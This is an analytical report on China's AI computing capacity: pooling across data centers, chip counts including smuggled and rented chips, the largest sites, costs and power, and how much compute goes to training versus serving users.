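The government's longer-term answer to idle chips is compute pooling, which means linking data centers under different owners so that jobs can go wherever there is spare capacity. The five-year plan calls the result a National Unified Computing Power Network. In outline, a job goes through four steps:

1. The owner of a data center registers its capacity with a platform: how many chips it has, of what type, with what software, at what price and when they are free.
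2. A customer submits a job and its requirements, such as eight chips for six hours and data that must stay in the province. Scheduling software picks a suitable site.
3. The customer's program and data travel to the site over fibre-optic cable, unless a copy is already there.
4. The site runs the job and returns the result, and the platform records the chip time and bills the customer.

The second step is hard because a program written for Nvidia chips may not run on Huawei's without changes, so a site with free chips may still be unsuitable. Owners also have to trust the platform and agree on prices. State media outlets CGTN and People's Daily acknowledge difficulties in sharing capacity across regions.

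Inference suits this arrangement well. A question to a chatbot and its answer usually total a few kilobytes. China has more than 70 high-speed routes between computing hubs, and CGTN reports a delay of about 20 milliseconds between the eight national hubs. A user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice that delay.

Small training jobs are also easy to place. Suppose a hospital wants to adapt an existing model using 100 gigabytes of its own records. The data takes 80 seconds to arrive at 10 gigabits per second. After that, the job needs only a server or two in one building, and the distance to the hospital no longer matters.

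### Training one model across distant sites

Training a very large model is different, because slow links leave expensive chips waiting for each other's results. This is a problem even inside a data center, where Huawei's link technology has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

An invented example shows what happens over a long distance. Two sites each hold a copy of a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Each site computes for 16 seconds on its own share of the data, and then the sites exchange a correction for every parameter. At two bytes per correction, each site has to send 1 terabyte. Over a line that carries 400 gigabits per second, this takes

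8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 20 seconds.

If the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they work for 16 seconds out of every 36, an efficiency of 44%. Reaching 98% would require cutting the exchange to about a third of a second, which would take about 60 such lines. This is possible between two sites because a single fibre can carry dozens of channels at that speed, but it would require reserving most of a long-distance fibre for one customer.

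Distance also causes delay, which more bandwidth doesn't fix. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through fibre. In some training methods, chips share the work on each layer of the model and must exchange results several times per layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, the delay over that distance would add 4 seconds to every training step. Developers therefore try to keep these exchanges between nearby chips.

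They can also make the sites exchange corrections less often. If the two sites in the example computed for 100 steps between exchanges, they would work for 1,600 seconds and wait for 20, an efficiency of almost 99% over a single line. But the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each step even when chip efficiency is high.

### The 40-city test network

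In December 2025 China opened the Future Network Test Facility, a research network with 55,000 km of fibre linking 40 cities. Introl, relaying press reports, says the network's pooled computing power reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. If this were true of frontier training, Chinese developers could combine chips across the country and would have little need for giant sites.

The published numbers don't establish the 98% claim. Liu Yunjie, the project's director, said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters typically takes more than 500,000 steps. Each step takes about 16 seconds on the new network and would take over 20 seconds longer without its guaranteed connections. These times compare the new network with a worse one. Testing the claim requires the time for the same step on the same chips at a single site, which Introl doesn't give. For the claim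 to hold, that time would have to be about 15.7 seconds.

Another demonstration is less impressive than it sounds. Liu's team sent 72 terabytes of telescope data in under 1.6 hours, compared with an estimated 699 days on the ordinary internet. The team's transfer works out to about 100 gigabits per second, which is good but not extraordinary for a research network. The estimate for the ordinary internet works out to less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections.

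It also isn't clear what the 98% refers to. A pool that runs thousands of separate jobs, each at one site, could easily be almost as efficient as a single data center. Two or three sites linked by reserved fibre might also come close when training one large model, especially if they rarely exchanged results. The 40 cities are the extent of the network, not the number of places that took part in a training run. Without the number of sites and chips, and some measure of the finished model's quality, the claim is weak evidence that China can train frontier models on chips spread across distant sites.

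### A public utility or a reserve for a few laboratories

The network's design suggests that its main purpose is to make AI cheap and widely available. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, has said the aim is to make computing affordable for small businesses, according to The Star. Bloomberg's sources name health care, transport and city management as intended uses. Connecting scattered sites helps these users a lot, but a laboratory trying to train the world's largest model would prefer one enormous site to itself.

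But part of the program would suit such a laboratory well. The industry ministry wants clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 chips, and by June 2026 China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips each. In July, the NDRC announced that the first 100,000-chip cluster made entirely with domestic technology had begun operating. This is apparently the Dawning 8000, a Sugon system described in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Guo Liang, an engineer at CAICT, told People's Daily that the 2030 targets reflect technological competition and security as well as industrial needs.

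The state could redirect this capacity to a few developers if it decided that AGI was urgent. It owns the telecom operators, and officials could use a national scheduling platform to find free chips. They might need only one or two of the largest sites rather than all 40 cities. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each 40% as fast as an H100, would amount to 40,000 H100e. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, although a new cluster of domestic chips might well be less efficient.

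The shared network doesn't rule out a later race to AGI, and its largest clusters make one easier, but that doesn't show that the state plans one. The clearest sign of such a plan would be a laboratory getting most of a very large public cluster for months at a time, leaving less for other users. In 2024, when some 260,000 chips were idle, the government could have offered capacity to leading developers with very little effect on anyone else. Much of it was too scattered for frontier training, but the developers could still have used it for experiments or to free their better chips for training. Instead, some local governments tried to persuade cloud companies to rent it.

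## Counts of chips and data centers

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned AI chips with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. ChinaTalk's count for China is higher, at 2.8 million, mainly because it includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

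Counting chips avoids some of the problems with spending totals, such as the effect of higher prices. But sellers report only part of China's supply, and analysts have to estimate the rest from court cases, press reports and satellite images.

### Chips that Chinese companies bought openly

Analysts usually start with chip sellers' figures. Nvidia reported its revenue from the H20, and almost all H20s went to China, so analysts can estimate the number of chips by dividing that revenue by an average price. Nvidia gave no separate figures for the A800 and H800. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the counts for those chips are inferred from China's total purchases from Nvidia at the time.

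Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to China because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The total of about 1.31 million is within about 5% of the 1.25 million in ChinaTalk's count.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both calculate H100e from speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and the H20 as 0.15. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than any other Nvidia model, but they add only about 224,000 H100e to its stock.

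### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of them. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

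Epoch AI reduces this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. The increase matters most. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which implies four smuggled chips for each known one. But it considers detection rates from 10% to 80% possible, which imply from 10 down to 1.25 smuggled chips for each known one.

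The other method starts inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

The first method gives about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk has a lower median, 452,000, mostly because it assumes that fewer of the smuggled chips were B200s and similar new models. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips that year. These estimates can change quickly, and news of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

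Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In a separate study of customs records, Epoch estimated that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, nearly twice the share that Chinese companies officially own. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, since adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to the official 1.1 million gives about 1.8 million, or 9% of a world total of roughly 20 million.

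### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest uncertainty. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The bottom comes from press reports of actual rentals. The top is an estimate of everything on the market. To get it, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted chips that belong to China, to companies without a cloud business, or to clouds that reserve them for American frontier labs.

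The top of the range, 9 million H100e, is a poor guide to actual use, because Chinese companies could be using that many only if almost no one else were renting any. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest unknown in its estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle.

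Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips amount to about 37,500 H100e, so reaching ChinaTalk's total would take about 27 deals of that size.

ChinaTalk's total is also consistent with the known data center capacity. Chinese hyperscalers rent about 4 gigawatts abroad, according to SemiAnalysis figures in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 860 H100e per megawatt. At that density, 1.03 million H100e would need 1.2 gigawatts, which would leave about 2.8 gigawatts for TikTok and ordinary cloud services.

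Chinese developers can probably use these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the distance to Beijing matters little if all the chips training a model are at one site in Malaysia. One reader made a similar objection in a comment on the article and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

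### How the estimates fit together

| What the estimate counts | H100e at about the end of 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Official imports and Huawei chips (Epoch AI) | 1.1 million | not given |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chips rented abroad (King) | probably near 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |
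| All Chinese compute, owned or rented (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Compute used by OpenAI alone (Epoch AI) | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree much less than their totals suggest. ChinaTalk counts 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 701,000 from Huawei. The sum, 1.16 million, is almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. ChinaTalk also counts 204,000 from other Chinese chipmakers, 452,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented.

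ChinaTalk took most of its numbers for the first two items from Epoch AI, so the agreement on them isn't independent confirmation. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on demand for computing, also came to about 2.8 million. Another check comes from a government speech, cited by a reader under ChinaTalk's article, that put China's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

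The estimate of 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its computers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so the fair comparison is with the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese organisations own or rent, not the 1.1 million they officially own. OpenAI alone had about 60% as much computing power as all of China. The five American developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100e, more than twice the Chinese total.

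Chinese developers also have to share the 2.8 million H100e with one another and with telecom operators, local governments and thousands of cloud customers. ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data center capacity, according to SemiAnalysis. If it also had a fifth of the H100e, it would have 560,000, slightly fewer than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers.

China's share has probably fallen since then. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's official count rose from 1,590 to 2,592 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 1.9-fold a year.

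### The largest sites

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. In August 2026, its computing capacity was about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, so the figure is now 5.5%.

Epoch AI also lists a Chinese site larger than Horinger, a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e. The data center company VNET runs it, and Epoch AI thinks, but isn't sure, that the chips belong to ByteDance. The table uses Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), *Colossus 1* (2026), *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). The Colossus 2 figures are from August, the latest month for which Epoch AI gives a cost.

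| Site | Main chips | H100e | IT power (MW) | Estimated cost | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion | $32,000 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 340 | $12.9 billion | $47,000 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 221 | $8.4 billion | $68,000 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei 910B, 910C | 81,000 | 170 | $6.4 billion | $79,000 |
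| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 | $6.4 billion | $200,000 |

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof shows roughly how much power the building can use. Epoch AI identifies the equipment in satellite images, estimates the power and works out how many chips that power could run. It also looks for signs that a building is in use. At Horinger, it saw cars parked in front of a finished building and blur from spinning fans. At Zhangbei, snow had settled in some fan openings in December 2025, which suggested that those fans were off.

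A data center's true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error of that size would put Horinger between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100e. Even the higher number is 8% of Colossus 2's current size.

### Why concentration matters more than the total

A national total includes every chip, wherever it is, but a frontier training run needs most of its chips close together. Suppose a developer has all of Horinger for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier example:

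81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Ulanqab and 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Colossus 2 at its current size. If all 1.8 million H100e inside China were in 180 centers of 10,000 each, their combined computing power would be 22 times Horinger's, but the largest run at any one site would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of what Horinger could do.

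These figures are upper limits. Huawei's chips may not reach 40% in a very large run. A site can also have several users, and Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center even if no fast network connects them.

Concentration is also better evidence about goals, because serving chatbot users doesn't require a huge site. But cheap power and land can attract any kind of AI work to one place. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and currently intends to use them only to answer users' requests, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so the cluster would have about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. The site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip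 order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

VNET's campus is a more likely place for training. VNET says the campus is designed for large language models and handles training-related work. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, about a fifth the size of the largest American site expected then, up from about 8% today. That depends on construction going to plan and on Huawei delivering enough chips.

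Analysts may have missed larger Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures it takes from Epoch AI as lower bounds. Analysts are much less likely to have missed a site comparable to Colossus 2. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, even 1 million H100e would need about 2.1 gigawatts, more than any AI data center in the world now has, and the cooling equipment would be very hard to hide.

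### What the money buys

Horinger's estimated cost works out to $79,000 per H100e, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2. If these costs were typical, American companies' 5.6-fold lead in 2026 spending would become a much larger lead in computing power:

5.6 × (79,000 ÷ 32,000) = about 14.

However, Epoch AI seems to have calculated these costs from each site's power rather than from what the owners paid, because all five sites in the table come to almost exactly $38 million per megawatt. If so, the difference between $79,000 and $32,000 only reflects how much less computing Huawei's chips do with the same electricity. Since buildings and cooling are cheaper in China, the true Chinese cost may be lower.

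The ratio also depends on which sites are compared. Colossus 2 has some of Nvidia's newest chips, while many American data centers still use older ones. Comparing Ulanqab with Colossus 1 instead gives a ratio of about 8, so a reasonable range for the American lead in new computing power is perhaps 8 to 14 times.

Sales confirm that Chinese companies have often paid a lot for computing power. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s equal to about 220,000 H100e, or $82,000 per H100e before paying for a building. The H20 is better value for serving users than this figure suggests. Smuggled chips were much cheaper for the same arithmetic speed. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold about $1 billion worth in mid-2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e, or $23,000 per H100e. Even with the smugglers' markup, a company that wanted training capacity had a strong financial reason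 to buy them.

A company that pays $79,000 per H100e is spending more than its chip count suggests. But the chip count matters far more than the spending when judging whether the company could train a frontier model.

### Data center power

The two countries look much closer in data center power capacity. The International Energy Agency puts it at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of 1.9. Other estimates for China are similar. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts, and Goldman Sachs expected 30 by the end of 2025.

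Most of this power goes to uses other than AI, such as storing files, streaming video and running payment systems. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China would need about 4 gigawatts, a seventh of the country's data center capacity. If the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100e, then at the Abilene site's ratio they would need about 17 gigawatts, a third of American data center capacity.

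The same amount of power can also run very different amounts of AI computing. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has almost exactly as much IT power as Horinger, but only 40% as many H100e because it uses H20s. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt, two and a half times as many as Horinger.

Analysts don't always measure the same power, either. A site's total capacity is 20–50% higher than its IT power because of cooling and other overheads, and average use is typically 60–80% of capacity. Some of the IT power also goes to equipment other than AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a 400-megawatt data center has about 312 megawatts left for GPUs after cooling, ordinary processors and storage.

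Power figures are more useful for judging how fast China could expand if it had more chips. SemiAnalysis counts 20 gigawatts of Chinese data centers under construction, and the research firm Rystad Energy expects 60 gigawatts in total by 2030, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. With chips like those at Abilene, a quarter of the 20 gigawatts under construction could hold more than 4 million H100e, over twice as many as China had within its borders at the end of 2025.

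## How much of the spending goes to training rather than serving users

Chinese companies probably use about a quarter of their AI computing capacity to develop models and the rest to run them, but the evidence fits any share for development from about an eighth to a half. None of the big companies seems to publish the split, so analysts have to infer it from lists of the work that Chinese AI chips do, start-ups' stock market filings and the results of Alibaba's separate businesses.

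### Why capex hides the use

Capital expenditure shows who bought a chip but not how they use it, and that use can change from month to month. ChinaTalk describes training clusters as running at full capacity for weeks or months, then sitting idle or switching to inference until the next training run.

Start-ups make the accounts harder to read because they rent computing power. MiniMax does all its research and development on rented cloud computing, and Z.ai seems to do most of it that way, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The cost of the chips MiniMax uses for training therefore appears in a cloud company's capex, along with the cost of chips rented to banks and carmakers.

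Big internet companies also use AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the videos, products and advertisements each user sees. Outside estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggest that these systems used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have similar businesses, so they probably use a good part of their chips for recommender systems too.

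### Counting the workloads

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI chips do in a year. It has five steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommender systems, video generation, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users aren't always busy, because demand drops at night and companies keep some spare capacity for peaks. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time, so the country needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = about 431,000 H100e for inference.
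3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each provides 2,336 hours, so training needs 298 million ÷ 2,336 = about 128,000 H100e.
4. The two pools add up to about 558,000 H100e, and training accounts for 23% of them.
5. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the AI chips China has bought are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives the total of 2.8 million.

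ChinaTalk acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses. The largest item in the first step is 50,000 H100e for companies that build AI models into their own software. To get that figure, ChinaTalk estimated American use, partly from OpenAI's figures on its business customers, and assumed that Chinese use is 40% as large. It estimates 30,000 H100e for recommender systems and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, and is least confident in the 45,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

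ChinaTalk's estimate of training compute starts from DeepSeek's V3 model, whose final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk raised this by half because it suspects that Chinese developers understate how much computing they use. It then estimated the needs of five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military organisations, and added video models, image models and simulations for self-driving cars. The total is about 70 times the adjusted V3 figure.

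Training's 23% share is fairly robust to the assumption about how busy inference chips are. It falls to 18% if they are busy 40% of the time and rises to 27% if they are busy 70% of the time. Doubling the training hours has a larger effect, raising the share to 37%.

The final step is the weakest because it seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for most of the year. Averaged over a year, 298 million hours of training use only about 34,000 H100e. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 H100e in use on average. If that is 20% of the total, the total is about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's figure. The close match with ChinaTalk's separate count of chips is therefore weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears.

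This correction also lowers training's share from 23% of the chips in the two pools to 13% of the time that chips spend working (34,000 ÷ 271,000). The 23% figure is closer to what companies pay for, because a chip reserved for training costs money even when it is idle. Neither figure covers the remaining 2.2 million H100e in ChinaTalk's total. If companies are holding many of those chips for future training runs, training's share of spending could be much higher.

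### What token counts add

Companies and officials publish figures for the tokens their models process, which gives a check on the inference side. ByteDance's Doubao models have grown very quickly:

| Month | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
| September 2025 | more than 30 trillion |
| March 2026 | more than 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | 180 trillion |

The 2025 figures come from KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from TechNode's *doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) and TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). All of them originally came from ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, which has an interest in reporting large numbers.

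The National Data Administration put China's total usage at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). By June it was more than 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The two totals probably don't count the same things, because subtracting Doubao's tokens leaves about 20 trillion a day for everyone else in March and 320 trillion in June. That would be a sixteenfold increase in three months, while Doubao grew by half.

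Either total is far too large for ChinaTalk's estimate at face value. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour when it converts business use into chips. At that speed, all 237,000 H100e could process

237,000 × 24 × 0.8 million = about 4.6 trillion tokens a day,

a thirtieth of the March total. To process 140 trillion would take more than 7 million H100e, several times as many as China has.

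The likely explanation is that most of the tokens are much cheaper than ChinaTalk assumed. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Suppose it uses 20 billion parameters for each token and the chips reach 20% of an H100's peak speed. Then one H100e handles

2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 20 × 10⁹) = 5,000 tokens a second,

or 18 million an hour. At this speed, 140 trillion tokens a day need about 320,000 H100e, not very far from ChinaTalk's figure, and 500 trillion need about 1.2 million. The true speed varies a great deal. A chip can read the tokens of a long prompt all at once, but it has to write a reply one token at a time, which is much slower.

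The mix of uses has also changed. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* attributes most of the growth to AI-generated video. AI agents also contribute to the growth, because they take many steps per request and often reread long files. In Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the venture capital firm Qiming, said that coding and agents use tokens on a completely different scale from the chatbots of the past two or three years.

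Token counts are therefore a poor measure of computing power, but they show that inference is growing fast. If serving users kept 1.2 million H100e busy by June 2026, China would need about 2.1 million for inference at 55% utilisation, and ChinaTalk's training pool would be only 6% of the total. The 6% figure assumes that training hadn't grown, which is unlikely.

### What the start-ups' filings show

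ChinaTalk's estimate for training also looks too low. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the combined $357 million would buy between 119 million and 238 million GPU-hours. ChinaTalk's estimate for the entire country, including much larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, is only 298 million H100e-hours.

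Different definitions may explain some of this gap. A start-up pays for rented chips even when they are waiting for the next experiment, whereas ChinaTalk counts only the hours when chips are working. But it's hard to believe that two small companies account for 40–80% of China's model development. If the true training hours were three times ChinaTalk's figure and inference stayed at 431,000 H100e, training would take 47% of the chips in the two pools.

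Denain and Wu used the filings for a different purpose, to find out how much R&D computing goes to the final training runs of released models. The filings don't give this directly, so they estimated the cost of each run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu drew random values for utilisation and price 50,000 times from plausible ranges to measure the uncertainty in their results. They also matched each company's spending to models it released about three months later, because companies pay for the work before a model comes out.

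| Company | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data, failed attempts and models that the companies never released. Judging Chinese developers' effort by the cost of their final training runs would miss at least three-quarters of it.

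Companies that are catching up might spend a larger share of their R&D budget on final training runs, since they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost about $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low, because the R&D spending still includes the cost of developing Hailuo. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, Denain and Wu don't conclude whether companies that are catching up spend a larger share on final runs, and that seems right.

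OpenAI is also the best available comparison for the split between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, and that R&D had the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used about 5% of its total compute. OpenAI says it wants to build AGI, so spending a small share of compute on final runs is compatible with that goal.

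### What Alibaba's separate businesses earn and lose

Alibaba now reports its AI laboratory separately from its cloud business, which makes it the most informative of the big Chinese companies on this question. The new unit, AI Labs and Applications, combines the researchers who build the Qwen models with the Qwen app and an office assistant. Its results for July–September 2026, as 饶 reports them, look very different from the cloud unit's:

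| Billions of yuan | AI cloud and computing | AI labs and applications |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 61.0 | 4.4 |
| Growth in a year | 53% | 51% |
| Adjusted profit or loss | +8.8 | −10.5 |

Cloud revenue from outside customers grew even faster, by 64%. Revenue from AI-related products at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row, reaching 17.9 billion yuan.

Alibaba's unit had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, so its costs were about 14.9 billion yuan, or roughly $2.2 billion, for the quarter. Training accounts for only part of that, since the unit also pays staff, advertises its products and runs the Qwen app. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and the app's inference costs. The loss was 3.4 billion yuan a year earlier and 13.9 billion in April–June 2026. The recent improvement doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba is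 training less. 王 says the company spent aggressively early in the year to win users for the app and then became more selective.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the training share. If AI products have the same 14.5% profit margin as the rest of the cloud business, they cost Alibaba about 15.3 billion yuan to provide. Even if the laboratory unit spent all of its 14.9 billion yuan on developing models, that would be 49% of the two combined. If it spent half on model development, the share would be 25%, close to ChinaTalk's figure.

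This calculation misses the training that cloud customers do. Alibaba named AI laboratories' training and inference needs as a source of cloud growth, along with demand from the internet, car, robotics, finance and biotechnology industries (陈, 2026, *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出*). When a start-up rents Alibaba's chips to train a frontier model, Alibaba records a cloud sale. Alibaba also doesn't say how much its own laboratory pays the cloud unit for chips. If the laboratory pays less than the full cost, its share of the spending is higher than it appears.

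Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of those in use served outside customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That left less than 40% for Qwen, the app and Alibaba's other work. A company short of chips and focused above all on reaching AGI would probably have kept more of them. But this is only modest evidence against racing to AGI, because Chinese developers still did most of their training on foreign chips at the time, and T-Head's chips may have been worth more to customers than to Alibaba's researchers.

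### A range for 2026

The table starts from the capex of China's leading companies to give a rough estimate of their spending on frontier development in 2026. It multiplies four numbers to get spending on equipment for developing frontier models, then applies a fifth number to get the part for final training runs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the leading companies | $100 billion | $120 billion | $140 billion |
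| Share that goes to AI | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of AI equipment used to develop models | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of development aimed at frontier models | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| **Equipment for frontier development** | **$5 billion** | **$16 billion** | **$50 billion** |
| Share of development for final runs | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| **Equipment for final runs** | **$0.5 billion** | **$2.3 billion** | **$12 billion** |

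The high capex figure is Moody's forecast, and the low one assumes that ByteDance spends only what it planned in May. The share that goes to AI is an assumption that leaves room for warehouses, ordinary servers and other equipment. ChinaTalk estimates that training takes up 13% of working time and 23% of chips. The low value for the development share is slightly above the first figure, the middle value is close to the second, and the high value is OpenAI's split in 2025. The next row excludes models for driving, recommendations and other narrow uses, and no source gives a good figure for it. The last share ranges from about OpenAI's level to MiniMax's.

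The lowest and highest estimates are right only if every assumption is off in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside the range. The share assumed to go to development affects the result most. Raising it from 25% to 50% doubles the middle estimate to $31 billion, whereas using Moody's full capex forecast adds less than $3 billion.

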